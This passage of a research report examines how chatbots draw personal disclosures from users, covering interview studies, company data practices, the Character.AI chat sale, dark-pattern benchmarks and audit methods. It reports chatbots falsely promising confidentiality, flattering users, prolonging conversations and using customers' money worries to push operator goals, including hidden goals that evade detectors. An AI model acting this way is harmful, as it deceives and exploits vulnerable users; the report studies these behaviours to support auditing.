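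Cao and colleagues' participants confided in chatbots even though they knew that no one was there and that the chatbot didn't care about them. Their accounts count against one version of the common view that chatbots draw out secrets by seeming human, in which users confide because they are fooled. The interviews can't rule out another version, argued by Reeves and Nass, in which human-like behaviour sets off social habits whatever the user believes, because people are poor at reporting their own habits.

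Some participants also said that human likeness mattered. One let their guard down with an empathetic chatbot because "it seems more human and less robotic". The woman who had lost her father said she would be less open about trauma with a chatbot that seemed fake.

A third explanation is that people give a chatbot more context because context improves the answer, much as they would describe their symptoms fully to a doctor they didn't especially like. The chatbot's human likeness has little to do with it. Several of Cao and colleagues' participants valued the quality of the advice and gave personal details to get it.

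How best to protect users depends on why they confide. If they confide because they are fooled, regular reminders that Mira is software should help. If they confide because Mira's replies fit what they have said and how they feel, reminders may do very little, and Cao and colleagues doubt that they would be enough. A reply can mention what someone said last week and correctly identify why they are upset without inventing feelings or making a false promise. Such a reply could elicit a great deal while being entirely honest, so whether it harms the user depends largely on what the operator does with what the user discloses.

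Empathy can also backfire. Some participants became suspicious when a chatbot failed at a task and then sympathised with their frustration. One felt that the chatbot was trying to manipulate them and became less open. A few participants mistakenly took empathy as a sign of security. One assumed that the makers of Flourish, the wellbeing companion, would protect personal details because the app was meant for emotional support.

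Cao and colleagues interviewed only people who had already perceived empathy from a chatbot, so "almost all" means almost all of a group for whom the effect was likely. The sample excluded people who find chatbots cold or who stop typing when one sympathises with them.

### Trust in the companion, distrust of the company

The 15 companion users whom Chiu and Foote interviewed in early 2025 attributed their disclosure more to the companion's human likeness. One began with basic facts and shared more as the companion came to seem "more human" day by day. Social Penetration Theory describes the same gradual deepening between people. Others said the companion's memory made them feel that it knew them. One said the friendly tone made it easy to overshare, "especially by mistake".

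The findings may differ from those of the Duke interviews because the participants used different products. Most of Chiu and Foote's participants used Replika, which has a name, a face and a continuing personality, and the researchers recruited partly from a Reddit forum for Replika enthusiasts. All of Cao and colleagues' participants used ChatGPT. Participants in both sets of interviews still talked about memory and feeling understood, so a persona may add to that feeling but not be necessary for it.

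Chiu and Foote describe users weighing two kinds of privacy, one concerning the companion itself and the other concerning the company, which stores everything. Many participants trusted the companion but were wary of its maker. "It's mostly the company behind it that gives me more privacy concerns," one said. To protect themselves, they gave false names or separate email addresses, and treated text as safer than photographs because they thought nobody could trace text to them. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this confidence in text is misplaced.

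Several participants worried less about the company having their data than about the company losing it, because their relationship with the companion consisted of those conversations. Such a user has a reason to resist the usual privacy advice, since deleting Mira's records would also delete Mira's memory of him.

### What people notice

People can report only the pressure they notice. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 participants eleven scenarios, each with one neutral reply and one that contained a dark pattern. Participants readily objected to prying questions, claims of false authority, sexual role-play and replies that seemed to favour a company's products. They were more likely to miss flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or to accept them as normal for chatbots, especially when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgment.

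Most participants resisted the dark patterns they recognised as deceptive or contrary to what they wanted, so it would be an exaggeration to say that people usually mistake dark patterns for help. A smaller group recognised a pattern and accepted it, or even preferred it, because it was comforting, convenient or fun. Some of those people may have disagreed with the researchers about what was good for them.

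The results fit Zhan and colleagues' trial, where people were annoyed by the chatbots that interrogated them but not by the sympathetic one. In real life, people would probably notice manipulation even less. Shi and colleagues' participants saw a neutral reply alongside the manipulative one, but Daniel has no neutral reply for comparison.

### Where records and self-reports agree or clash

In *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen surveyed 267 American users. Asked in general terms, 61% said they were uncomfortable sharing personal information with chatbots. Yet in the donated ChatGPT histories, more than 90% of participants eventually shared personal information every month.

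Much of this contradiction disappears when the questions become specific. In the survey, 95% were reluctant to share a credit card number, 91% a social security number and 83% a phone number. Only 29% felt that way about their income and 19% about their sexual orientation. Chiu and Foote likewise heard that people guard identifying details and talk more freely about their lives. The records are broadly consistent with this, as the most common kinds of personal data in the ChatGPT histories were locations, family and friends, health, work projects, and personal views and feelings.

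What people say and what they do seem to differ most on health. In the survey, 70% were reluctant to share medical information, yet health was the most common topic in the ChatGPT histories, and 51% of the conversations about it contained personal data. However, the survey and the histories covered different people. The survey recruited respondents through social media and the researchers' friends and colleagues, and more than half of them used chatbots no more than a few times a month. The wording may matter too, since "medical information" suggests a doctor's records, and someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash may not feel that they are sharing any.

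An observational study supports the idea that people forget about privacy while they work. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, observed ten computer science students using an imitation of ChatGPT to write emails and summarise documents containing personal details. The students, who didn't know the study was about privacy, concentrated on the tasks and showed little concern about it until a warning panel appeared in a second session. However, the researchers supplied the personal details, and people may take more care with their own.

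Records and interviews agree better on speech versus typing, and both suggest that people open up more when they speak. A few of Cao and colleagues' participants chose to type because they found it easy to get carried away in a voice conversation. In the ChatGPT histories, companion talk was more than twice as common in speech as in text.

Neither conversation records nor users' own accounts can yet identify which disclosures people regret. Users say they overshare by accident, but a regretted message looks like any other in a log. Researchers could ask people who donate their transcripts to mark what they hadn't meant to reveal, and then examine what the chatbot wrote just before each disclosure.

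## What companies do with what users tell them

Mira's operator now has a record of Daniel's £6,000 debt. Mira is invented, but real companies publish policies and announcements about what they do with such messages. Since October 2026, court papers in Character.AI's bankruptcy have also covered the sale of users' conversations.

### From storage to training

OpenAI usually erases a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it. But in May 2025, the judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats it would otherwise have erased, and the order applied until September.

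The chatbot's memory can also keep a record of the debt after the conversation ends. ChatGPT can save a fact separately from the chat it came from, so to erase it, a user must delete both the chat and the memory. Users can also switch memory off. OpenAI says the feature gives people better answers without making them repeat themselves, as it would for Daniel if he later wanted help with a budget.

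Other people may also read the message. In its 2025 privacy notice for Gemini, Google warned users not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Reviewers read some chats to help improve the service. Google kept the reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted the originals, but disconnected them from the user's account. Removing the link to the account offers limited protection, because a long chat can identify its author without a name.

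Companies also train new models on chats. OpenAI does so by default for personal accounts but lets users opt out, while Meta AI offers no such choice. Anthropic used to leave consumer chats out of training, but in August 2025 it asked Claude's users to decide whether to allow it. It keeps the chats of people who agree for up to five years, compared with 30 days for those who refuse. Anthropic said the data would make its models safer and more capable. That may be true, but the switch was set to "on" by default, much like CNIL's pre-ticked box.

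### Advertising based on conversations

In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and adverts they see on its apps. Its example was someone who chats about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and adverts for boots. Meta said this would make recommendations more relevant. People can adjust their general advertising preferences, but Meta announced no way to exclude AI chats. It left the European Union, Britain and South Korea out of the initial launch.

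Meta promised not to show adverts based on conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. The list does not include debt, so if Daniel had told Meta AI about the credit card, Meta could have used the conversation to show him adverts for loans, even if the chatbot had coaxed the fact out of him.

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT for American adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It matched adverts to the topic of the conversation and, if the user allowed personalisation, to past chats. OpenAI said the adverts would help pay for wider access. It promised to label them, keep them from influencing answers and avoid placing them near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Users could turn off personalisation, delete the data used for adverts or pay for a plan without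 adverts.

If OpenAI keeps to these rules, its adverts are less worrying than the chatbots in the sponsored-book experiment, which made the sales pitch in their own replies. OpenAI also promised not to sell users' data or show their conversations to advertisers. But if Daniel clicks an advert for debt consolidation that appeared because of what he typed, the lender can guess a lot about him without seeing the chat.

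In the same month, Anthropic announced that Claude would stay free of adverts. It argued that people tell Claude personal things, and that advertising would create an incentive to prolong conversations or turn them towards a purchase. Anthropic earns money from subscriptions and business customers, so this promise costs it less than it would cost Meta.

### What Character.AI put up for sale

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It wanted to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets, according to the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The platform had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it, as Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. At least seven families had sued the company, blaming its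 chatbots for suicides or other mental harm.

A plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The chats came with users' profiles, IP addresses and, for users the company had flagged, risk scores. In some chats, people had discussed self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists or doctors.

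Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for the platform and its chats. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the bidder offered $10 million in cash, would take on some liabilities and would receive $350,000 if another bidder won. The proposed contract did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections, and did not limit what the buyer could do with the data afterwards. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the deal depended on a court order moving the chats without further consent from users.

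Character.AI asked the court to let it keep the bidder's financial backer secret. It argued that naming the backer could expose its investment strategy and make it harder for the bidder to compete.

### The objections

American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data if the company's privacy policy prohibited it on the day the company filed for bankruptcy. The sale must then be consistent with the policy, or a court must approve it after an independent ombudsman has been appointed. Character.AI's policy told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but it also reserved the right to transfer their data if the business was sold. Character.AI argued that the policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a summary of news reports.

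The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous". Smalley reports that the office also pointed out that Character.AI had updated the policy on 1 July, while looking for a buyer. The office wanted the company to show whether earlier versions had allowed a transfer and how it had told users about any changes. The court later ordered the appointment of an ombudsman, and the Trustee selected Lucy Thompson, a data-privacy expert, according to *Keeping Kids Safe*, an announcement from Oregon's Department of Justice (Nguyen, 2026).

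On 14 October, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set out nine conditions for any buyer. These include effective age checks, the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers, and no training on chats beyond what users had agreed to (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*).

By 23 November the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, who asked the court to reject both the proposed terms and Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder. They objected that the buyer could resell the data and would not have to honour requests to delete it. They also argued that federal law forbids sharing the personal information of children under 13 without a parent's verified permission. The Illinois Attorney General noted that the only employee the buyer had to hire was Character.AI's top lawyer, although the company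 had told the court that it had no ties to the bidder.

The Consumer Federation of America, an alliance of consumer groups, wrote to Judge Brendan Shannon on 12 November. Its letter was not a formal objection and did not ask for a particular order. Rijo (2026) reports in *What the therapist bot heard* that Ben Winters, the federation's director of AI and privacy, warned that data brokers, advertising technology companies and surveillance contractors could abuse the chats. Winters also argued that users' conversations are built into Character.AI's models, and cited precedents for making companies delete models built on improperly obtained data. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) wanted the court to pause the sale until it knew how the company had built those models.

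### The ruling and the auction

In the last week of November, Judge Shannon approved Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind the bidder. Character.AI named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. As of 5 December, the court had not approved the sale itself, which it was due to consider on 7 and 8 December.

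Smirks and Pangs won the Character.AI auction with a bid worth more than $32 million (Character.AI Team, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026), including $24.7 million in cash (The News International, *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business*, 2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million.

Character.AI denies selling user data to a "data buyer". It says the chats are moving with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and histories. This benefits users who fear losing their conversations, as several of Chiu and Foote's interviewees did. But the buyer could ask each user for permission, and those who wanted to keep their companion could agree. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Smalley that customers should at least have to opt in.

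The company also announced that no accounts of under-18 users, or their data, would go to Smirks and Pangs. This meets much of the states' main demand, but the attorneys general wanted to protect any chat that a user wrote as a minor, and the announcement refers only to the accounts of "under-18 users". It may therefore leave out many people who confided in the chatbots as children. Some children give a false age when they sign up, and the states had warned that the company may have recorded children's data as adults' data. Others have since turned 18. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations in 2025, as Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, so someone who confided in a chatbot at 17 may well be an adult now.

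Leaving out an account also doesn't remove whatever the models learned from it. If Winters is right that the models contain users' conversations, the buyer will also get some trace of the children's chats.

The announcement describes Smirks and Pangs as committed to maintaining Character.AI's privacy standards. A blog post probably can't make that commitment binding, though a sale order could.

### What the chatbots promised

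Character.AI's users had heard something very different from the chatbots. The US Trustee quoted the reply given to someone who asked whether their conversations were private, and the Consumer Federation quoted one from its own tests:

| What the chatbot said | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay" | Ask a court to let it transfer the chats without asking users again |
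| "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." | Store the chat with the user's profile and IP address, and include it in a sale of the business |

Chatbots have made such claims repeatedly. In a January 2026 report that the federation enclosed with its letter, a researcher tested the five most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters on Character.AI, and all five claimed that the conversation was confidential. The sample is small, but it is better evidence of a pattern than Meta AI's single promise of secrecy.

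Few people would take the chatbot's phrase "give the okay" to mean accepting the privacy policy, though Character.AI could reply that it does. They would expect someone to ask them before sharing a particular conversation, and they accepted the policy long before anyone planned a sale. The timing of the promise is also worse than that of the policy, because the chatbot makes it just as the user is deciding whether to speak.

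Nor does it help that the characters are fictional, because someone who asks where their messages go wants to know about the real company.

### Incentive and intent

The documents show that companies can profit from what people tell chatbots. Meta earns more if personal details help it choose adverts that people click on. Character.AI's sale included advertising data as well as chats, and a platform that carries adverts benefits when people stay longer. None of this proves that either company designed its chatbots to extract secrets. The chatbots' promises may come from training text, and a company may store chats mainly so that users can return to them.

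The bankruptcy is limited evidence of motive, because a company that runs out of money has to sell what it owns, including data it collected for other reasons. Even if the July policy update was preparation for a sale, it wouldn't show why the chatbots had encouraged users to confide in them in earlier years. The price doesn't show what the chats are worth, because it also covers the brand, the apps and the models. The risk scores have an innocent explanation too, since a responsible company would want to identify users who might harm themselves.

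Proof of intent would have to come from internal documents, such as a system prompt. It is easier to show that Character.AI had reason to know about the problem. In June 2025, 22 organisations signed a complaint about "therapist" chatbots, and the report on the five characters' promises followed in January 2026. Yet in October, the US Trustee could still quote a Character.AI chatbot promising confidentiality. The company may have tried and failed to stop such replies.

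## Testing models and auditing apps for disclosure patterns

Researchers can test a language model directly, usually without the persona and instructions that an app adds, or audit an app by talking to the finished product. Outsiders can't read Character.AI's system prompt, for example, but they can ask its chatbots about privacy a hundred times and count how many answers make false promises. Model tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, but app audits come closer to what users encounter.

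### How a model test works

In the simplest test, researchers send a model a fixed prompt, such as a message thanking it for being the only one who understands. One message can't show how a chatbot behaves ten turns into a conversation, so some researchers have a second language model play the user. *CogManip* (2026) paired the same simulated user with 13 models, which produced 13,000 conversations. Because the simulated user stays the same, any differences between conversations are more likely to come from the models.

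Another language model, the judge, labels the replies according to written definitions, and people check a sample of its labels. The choice of judge can change the scores a lot. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 41.2% when GPT-5.4 was the judge and 28.5% when Claude Opus 4.6 was. Rankings tend to be steadier, so they deserve more trust than exact percentages. In *AnthroDial* (2026), human judges and two model judges all ranked GPT-5.5 fifth and a small Qwen model last among six models, though the small model's score ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 across these judges.

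### DarkBench and its 48%

Most later work starts from *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which tested 14 models on 660 prompts in six categories. Three judge models labelled the replies, and people reviewed the samples.

| Category | What the model does | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changes the meaning of a text it was asked to rephrase or summarise | 79% |
| User retention | Tries to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what it is | 77% |
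| Harmful generation | Produces harmful material, such as misinformation | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Suggests that it is a person or has feelings | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favours its maker's products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Is slightly dishonest in order to support the user's beliefs | 13% |

The average was 48%. Individual models ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

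The researchers designed the prompts to provoke dark patterns, so this doesn't mean that half of ordinary conversations contain one. Harmful generation is also an odd category to include, since a model that writes misinformation on request is doing what its user wants. Leaving it out would lower the average only to 47%. Kran and colleagues go too far when they conclude that companies "explicitly designed" some models to favour their own products. A high rate of brand bias can't show what anyone intended, and the researchers had no access to the private system prompts of commercial chatbots.

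*DarkBench+*, a 2026 conference paper by Liu, Jing and colleagues, tested nearly 40 newer and older models with 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. The average dark-pattern rate in English was 28.9%. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, 11.7% with its reasoning mode on, and Gemma 3 27B had the highest, 43.6%.

Much of the drop from 48% to 29% probably comes from the change of test rather than from better models. Llama 3 70B scored 61% on the old test and 30% on the new one in English, and its rate of anthropomorphisation fell from 60% to zero. For the new test, Liu and colleagues wrote new prompts, added categories and excluded refusals. User retention was still common on their test, at 75% in English. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so neither set of scores covers today's leading models.

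Neither benchmark has a category for needless requests for personal data. A chatbot could ask every user for their employer's name without raising its score, unless it also did something else the judges were looking for.

### Tests of companionship and flattery

Three other benchmarks examine chatbot behaviour that can make such a request easier to grant. To build *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) began with 53 Reddit posts about emotionally significant conversations with AI. They listed things users do, such as naming the chatbot or telling it about a death, and had language models write 368 prompts covering 31 of these behaviours. A judge model rated each reply for traits that encourage companionship, such as flattery or claims to have feelings, and for traits that set limits, such as suggesting that the user talk to a friend.

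All four models tested encouraged companionship more than they set limits. Gemma 3 did so most and Phi-4 least. None of the four was a dedicated companion, so an app's persona isn't the only source of this behaviour.

INTIMA comes closest to counting requests for data. Its "retention" label covers follow-up questions that prolong a conversation beyond what the user needs. But it treats "Is there anything on your mind?" much like "Which bank issued the card?", even though the second question could do far more harm.

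AnthroBench and ELEPHANT are less directly about disclosure. Kwok and colleagues describe AnthroBench as measuring human-like behaviour, including claims to be a person and attempts to build a relationship. They describe ELEPHANT as measuring social sycophancy in replies to people who want advice, such as accepting the user's account of a problem without challenging it. Mira's story about losing its savings would probably count against it on AnthroBench, and its praise for Daniel's bravery might count against it on ELEPHANT. But a chatbot with a reserved manner could do well on all three tests and still ask for Daniel's bank details.

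### What happens after the user steps back

Most of these tests evaluate a reply without controlling what the user disclosed earlier. In October 2026, Kwok and colleagues introduced TraDE (Trajectory-based Disclosure Evaluation) to test whether earlier disclosures matter. It uses the four levels of disclosure depth, from public information to emotional vulnerability, as a script.

A language model plays 42 invented people, each with a topic, such as family or career, and an insecurity, such as fear of abandonment. In one script, the person moves gradually from public facts to vulnerable feelings, and in another, they stay at the deepest level throughout. Both scripts end with the same message, so any consistent difference in the replies must come from what the person said before. The researchers run each script three times per person to average out some of the randomness in the models' replies.

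One study tested GPT-5.6 Sol and three smaller models, and scored their replies on 26 measures taken from AnthroBench, INTIMA and ELEPHANT. Conversation history made a statistically significant difference in 119 of 832 comparisons (14%) and had no detectable effect in the rest. The clearest differences were in whether the model accepted the user's own account. In one example, a user mentioned focusing on work and climbing. Qwen3-32B praised this as a smart way to manage energy when the conversation had deepened gradually, but described it as a "shield" against what the user was "really" feeling when the conversation had been intimate from the start.

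Neither the depth of the most intimate disclosure nor the order of disclosures made much difference. Spending more of the conversation at deeper levels seemed to matter more, but the researchers changed depth and duration together, so they can't separate their effects.

The effect also outlasted the intimate part of the conversation. In another script, the user opened up and then returned to public facts for four turns. Of the 38 differences present at the most intimate point, 30 were still detectable afterwards, with a median size of 58% of the original. One simulated user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks, then moved on to schedules and portfolio requirements. When the user later needed to find a project rubric, the model included advice in case the search "starts another panic attack".

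A caring friend might say the same, and some users would be grateful for it. But the chatbot may return to a subject after the user has changed it. An auditor would miss this by sending Mira only one message or by stopping as soon as the user opens up. A better test would continue after the user changes the subject and check whether Mira returns to it to ask for more. TraDE didn't measure that, and because its users are simulated, it can't show whether real people would then disclose more.

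Kwok and colleagues also compared eight models with human supporters in an older collection of emotional-support chats. All eight scored higher than the humans on INTIMA's retention label, whether disclosures were becoming deeper or shallower. The comparison is rough because the conversations were about different problems, but it suggests that models do more than human supporters to keep a conversation going.

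### Turning a disclosure against the customer

A shop's or airline's chatbot may also use what a customer reveals to sell something. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) describes a test in which an airline customer asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher and mentions that money is extremely tight. Without further instructions, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. After the operator told it to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

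The researchers built 540 such two-option decisions and tested 15 models. They asked each model repeatedly which option it preferred, and kept only the decisions where it had a clear preference. They then instructed it to steer customers towards the other option. Some customers disclosed a vulnerability, and otherwise identical customers said the opposite, for example that money was not an issue. Two judge models labelled all 619,600 replies, and two people checked 300 of them.

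Pushing the operator's option doesn't count as exploitation if the model argues from its merits. A reply exploits the customer if it uses their situation as a reason or as pressure. To measure whether models target vulnerable people, the researchers calculated:

**Targeting effect = (rise in exploitation for vulnerable customers when the operator sets a goal) − (the same rise for customers who said the opposite)**

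Subtracting the second figure removes any general increase in pushiness. Among the nine openly available models, the targeting effect was 10.4 percentage points for customers short of money and 6.7 points for anxious ones. It was slightly negative for customers who said they knew little about the subject, and close to zero for those with nobody to talk to.

Fourteen of the 15 models followed the operator's goal, and 12 used distress or money worries to promote it. The openly available models pushed the operator's option in 54% of replies when openly instructed to, compared with 14% without an instruction. The three Gemini models did so in about 90% of replies, and GPT-6.1 Sol in at most 2.1% under every instruction. GPT-5.4 mini pushed the option in 31% of replies, but it exploited statements about money problems less often than matching statements that money was no issue. Jiang and colleagues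 reasonably take these two GPT models as evidence that developers can build in protection.

Telling the openly available models to hide the goal reduced their pushing to 26%, but they still targeted people short of money about as much as before. Hiding the goal may therefore make a chatbot less pushy overall without making it fairer to these customers.

These tests involved single replies to invented customers, so they can't show how many people would take the voucher. They also cover what a chatbot does with a disclosure, not how it obtains one. But they make it more plausible that disclosure leads to steering, which is one part of the loop between the two. In the sponsored-book experiment, the chatbots chose when to personalise, whereas here the researchers controlled what the customer disclosed and found that it changed the sales pitch.

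### How well software detects exploitation

Jiang and colleagues then tried to detect exploitation from the conversation alone, since an outside auditor would see nothing else. They trained detectors to separate exploitative pushes from ordinary sales talk. Each made up half of the replies in the test sets, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best detector was right 79% of the time when it read only the reply and 83% when it also read the customer's message. Language models that were prompted with a question but given no special training averaged at most 62%.

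The detectors also missed more exploitation of vulnerable customers than of the comparison group. The researchers suggest this may be because comforting and manipulative sentences can both mention the customer's money worries. The detectors performed even worse on a kind of vulnerability that was absent from the training examples.

It was much harder to tell whether an operator had ordered the push. When the operator told the model to hide its goal, detectors trained on open sales goals did little better than chance, and two human readers were right 56% and 66% of the time. Adding hidden goals to the training examples improved the detectors considerably. Still, an auditor can often show that a reply exploits someone but cannot prove who is responsible. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals so that auditors can look them up.

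### Four measures for an elicitation audit

An audit for elicitation would need to compare a persona with a plainer chatbot and count the personal disclosures each elicits. Zhan and colleagues made a similar comparison, counting disclosures and requests for personal data with a benign chatbot as the baseline. This report proposes the following combination of measures and the name "disclosure uplift".

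- **Disclosure uplift** is the number of personal items people disclose to the persona minus the number they disclose to a neutral assistant on the same task.
- **The share of needed requests** is the proportion of the chatbot's requests for personal data that the task requires.
- **Truthfulness** is the proportion of disclosed items that are true. People who distrust a chatbot often protect themselves by lying, so a count of all items can exaggerate what it obtains.
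- **Promise accuracy** is the proportion of the chatbot's privacy promises that match what the operator does with the data.

Before reading any conversations, auditors should decide which facts a task needs. Otherwise, they may excuse a question because the chatbot made it sound reasonable. They should also report results for identifying details, health and money separately, not just as a total.

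Suppose auditors recruit 200 people who sleep badly to ask a chatbot for help winding down. They randomly assign half to Mira and half to a neutral assistant running on the same model. The results below are invented.

| Measure | Mira | Neutral assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Personal items disclosed per conversation | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Requests for personal data | 500 | 250 |
| Requests that the task needs | 200 (40%) | 200 (80%) |
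| Disclosed items that are true | 90% | 95% |
| Privacy promises | 50 | 10 |
| Accurate promises | 5 (10%) | 9 (90%) |

The disclosure uplift is 6.2 − 3.8 = 2.4 items per conversation, or about 5.6 − 3.6 = 2.0 counting only true items. If the standard deviation between conversations were 4 items, the 95% confidence interval for the 2.4 figure would be about 1.3 to 3.5, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

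Each chatbot made 200 requests that the task needed, but Mira also made 300 that it didn't need, compared with 50 for the neutral assistant. This suggests that Mira over-collects. People may tell Mira more because they enjoy its company, so the uplift in disclosure doesn't prove manipulation. The 45 false promises are stronger evidence of manipulation, and they would be a problem even if the uplift were zero.

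Auditors could test whether the promises caused the extra disclosures by adding a third group whose version of Mira makes no promises but is otherwise the same. If the uplift fell from 2.4 items per conversation to 1.0, the promises would account for about 1.4 items. This comparison would also help auditors avoid blaming a warm but honest companion for disclosures that false promises cause.

Simulated users could do part of this work. *CompanionBench* (2026) gives each simulated persona an inventory of disclosures, and an auditor could use such a list to record which items a chatbot asks for. Simulated users are good enough for counting requests and false promises, because the chatbot makes both, but measuring disclosure uplift still requires real people.

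Detecting rare behaviour requires many trials. If 300 conversations produce no false promises, the true rate could still be about 1%. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence, an auditor would need about 3,000 conversations with no false promises.

### Why most alarms can be false

Auditors can't read thousands of conversations closely, so they will want a detector to flag suspicious turns. If manipulation is rare, most of the turns that even a good detector flags can be false positives.

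If 200 of 10,000 chatbot turns (2%) are manipulative, a detector with 90% sensitivity catches 180 of them. If its specificity is 95%, it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 harmless turns, or 490. Only 180 of its 670 alarms, about 27%, are therefore correct.

The same detector would do much better where manipulation is more common:

| Where the detector looks | Share that is manipulative | Alarms that are right |
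|---|---|---|
| All turns in the invented example | 2% | 27% |
| A set of replies with 9.1% exploitative pushes, as in one analysis by Jiang and colleagues | 9.1% | 64% |
| Replies to goodbyes, at the rate the farewell audit found in five companion apps | 37.4% | 91% |

Auditors could therefore start with moments when pressure is likely, such as a goodbye or a refusal to answer. People would still have to review the flagged turns before anyone accused a company, but they would read 670 turns instead of 10,000.

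A detector that is often wrong about individual turns can still help estimate the overall rate. In the example, it flags 6.7% of turns, far more than the true 2%. An auditor who knows its error rates can correct for them:

**True rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

This gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02, or 2%. A small error in the assumed specificity can change this estimate considerably. If the detector's specificity were actually 94%, it would flag 7.7% of turns, and an auditor who assumed 95% would estimate the true rate at 3.2%. Auditors therefore need to measure a detector's errors on the kind of conversation they are auditing. One way is to plant known manipulations at fixed turns, as *AI Watchdog* (2026) did in its test conversations.

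### AI agents as auditors

An AI agent could open a companion app, hold the conversations and label the results. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, 2026) reports the most relevant trial, in which an agent inspected websites instead of chatbots. The agent visited the sites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal data. It followed the steps Californians take to request a copy of their data, but stopped before submitting any requests.

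The researchers compared the agent's labels with human labels for 100 of the sites. With its best instructions, the agent correctly judged whether a given pattern was present about 87% of the time. When it reported a pattern, it was right 88% of the time, but it missed about a quarter of the patterns that people had found. These figures cover only the sites where it finished the task. The agent's software reported success on 95% of the 100 sites, but the researchers' additional checks lowered that to 87%. The completion rate was 79% on the sites outside this group of 100.

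One of the eight patterns, "creating barriers", is close to the subject of a disclosure audit because it includes demands for more sensitive material than a request needs, such as a government ID. The agent found 86% of the cases that people had identified. An agent that can recognise an excessive demand in a form could plausibly recognise one in a chat.

It did much worse on information hidden in a workflow, where it found only about 40% of cases. Sun and colleagues think it had trouble combining clues from several pages. A companion that becomes slightly more intrusive each evening would pose a similar problem, because no single message contains the whole pattern. The agent would need to keep a record of every request and refusal to detect when Mira asks on Thursday for something Daniel declined to share on Monday.

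The agent's results also depended on its instructions. Telling it to act as an auditor made it find more patterns but also raise more false alarms. Adding examples of each pattern and the harm it causes made it far more accurate. An agent can't be expected to apply a definition consistently when trained people interpret it differently, as the two human annotators did at first. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.52 to 0.74 after they discussed their disagreements.

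The auditing agent may also fall for the patterns it is supposed to report. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) gave web agents tasks on sites with dark patterns. On the generated sites, the patterns succeeded against the agents in 60% to 79% of attempts, depending on the agent, compared with 31% for people. Those agents were trying to buy things or find information and weren't looking for manipulation, so an auditing agent might be harder to fool. Still, it would be safer to have one model play the user and another, which takes no part in the conversation, judge the transcript.

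Today's agents can probably complete more of the steps than the older ones used in both studies, but better models won't remove every obstacle. About a quarter of the incomplete workflows in Sun and colleagues' audit failed because of security measures such as CAPTCHAs, which the researchers chose not to evade. In the farewell audit, only two of the six companion apps allowed automated conversations through a programming interface. Agents can already do much of the repetitive work of an audit, but a person should check their labels and the cases they failed to finish.

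### What only companies and long trials can show

An outside audit can show that Mira makes false promises under test conditions. To find out how often it makes them to real users, auditors need a random sample of real conversations, with strong protection for the people in them. *AICompanionBench* (2026) notes that no public set of labelled companion conversations existed, even though users often post their chats online. Posted chats would be a poor substitute for a random sample because people tend to share the strange and funny ones.

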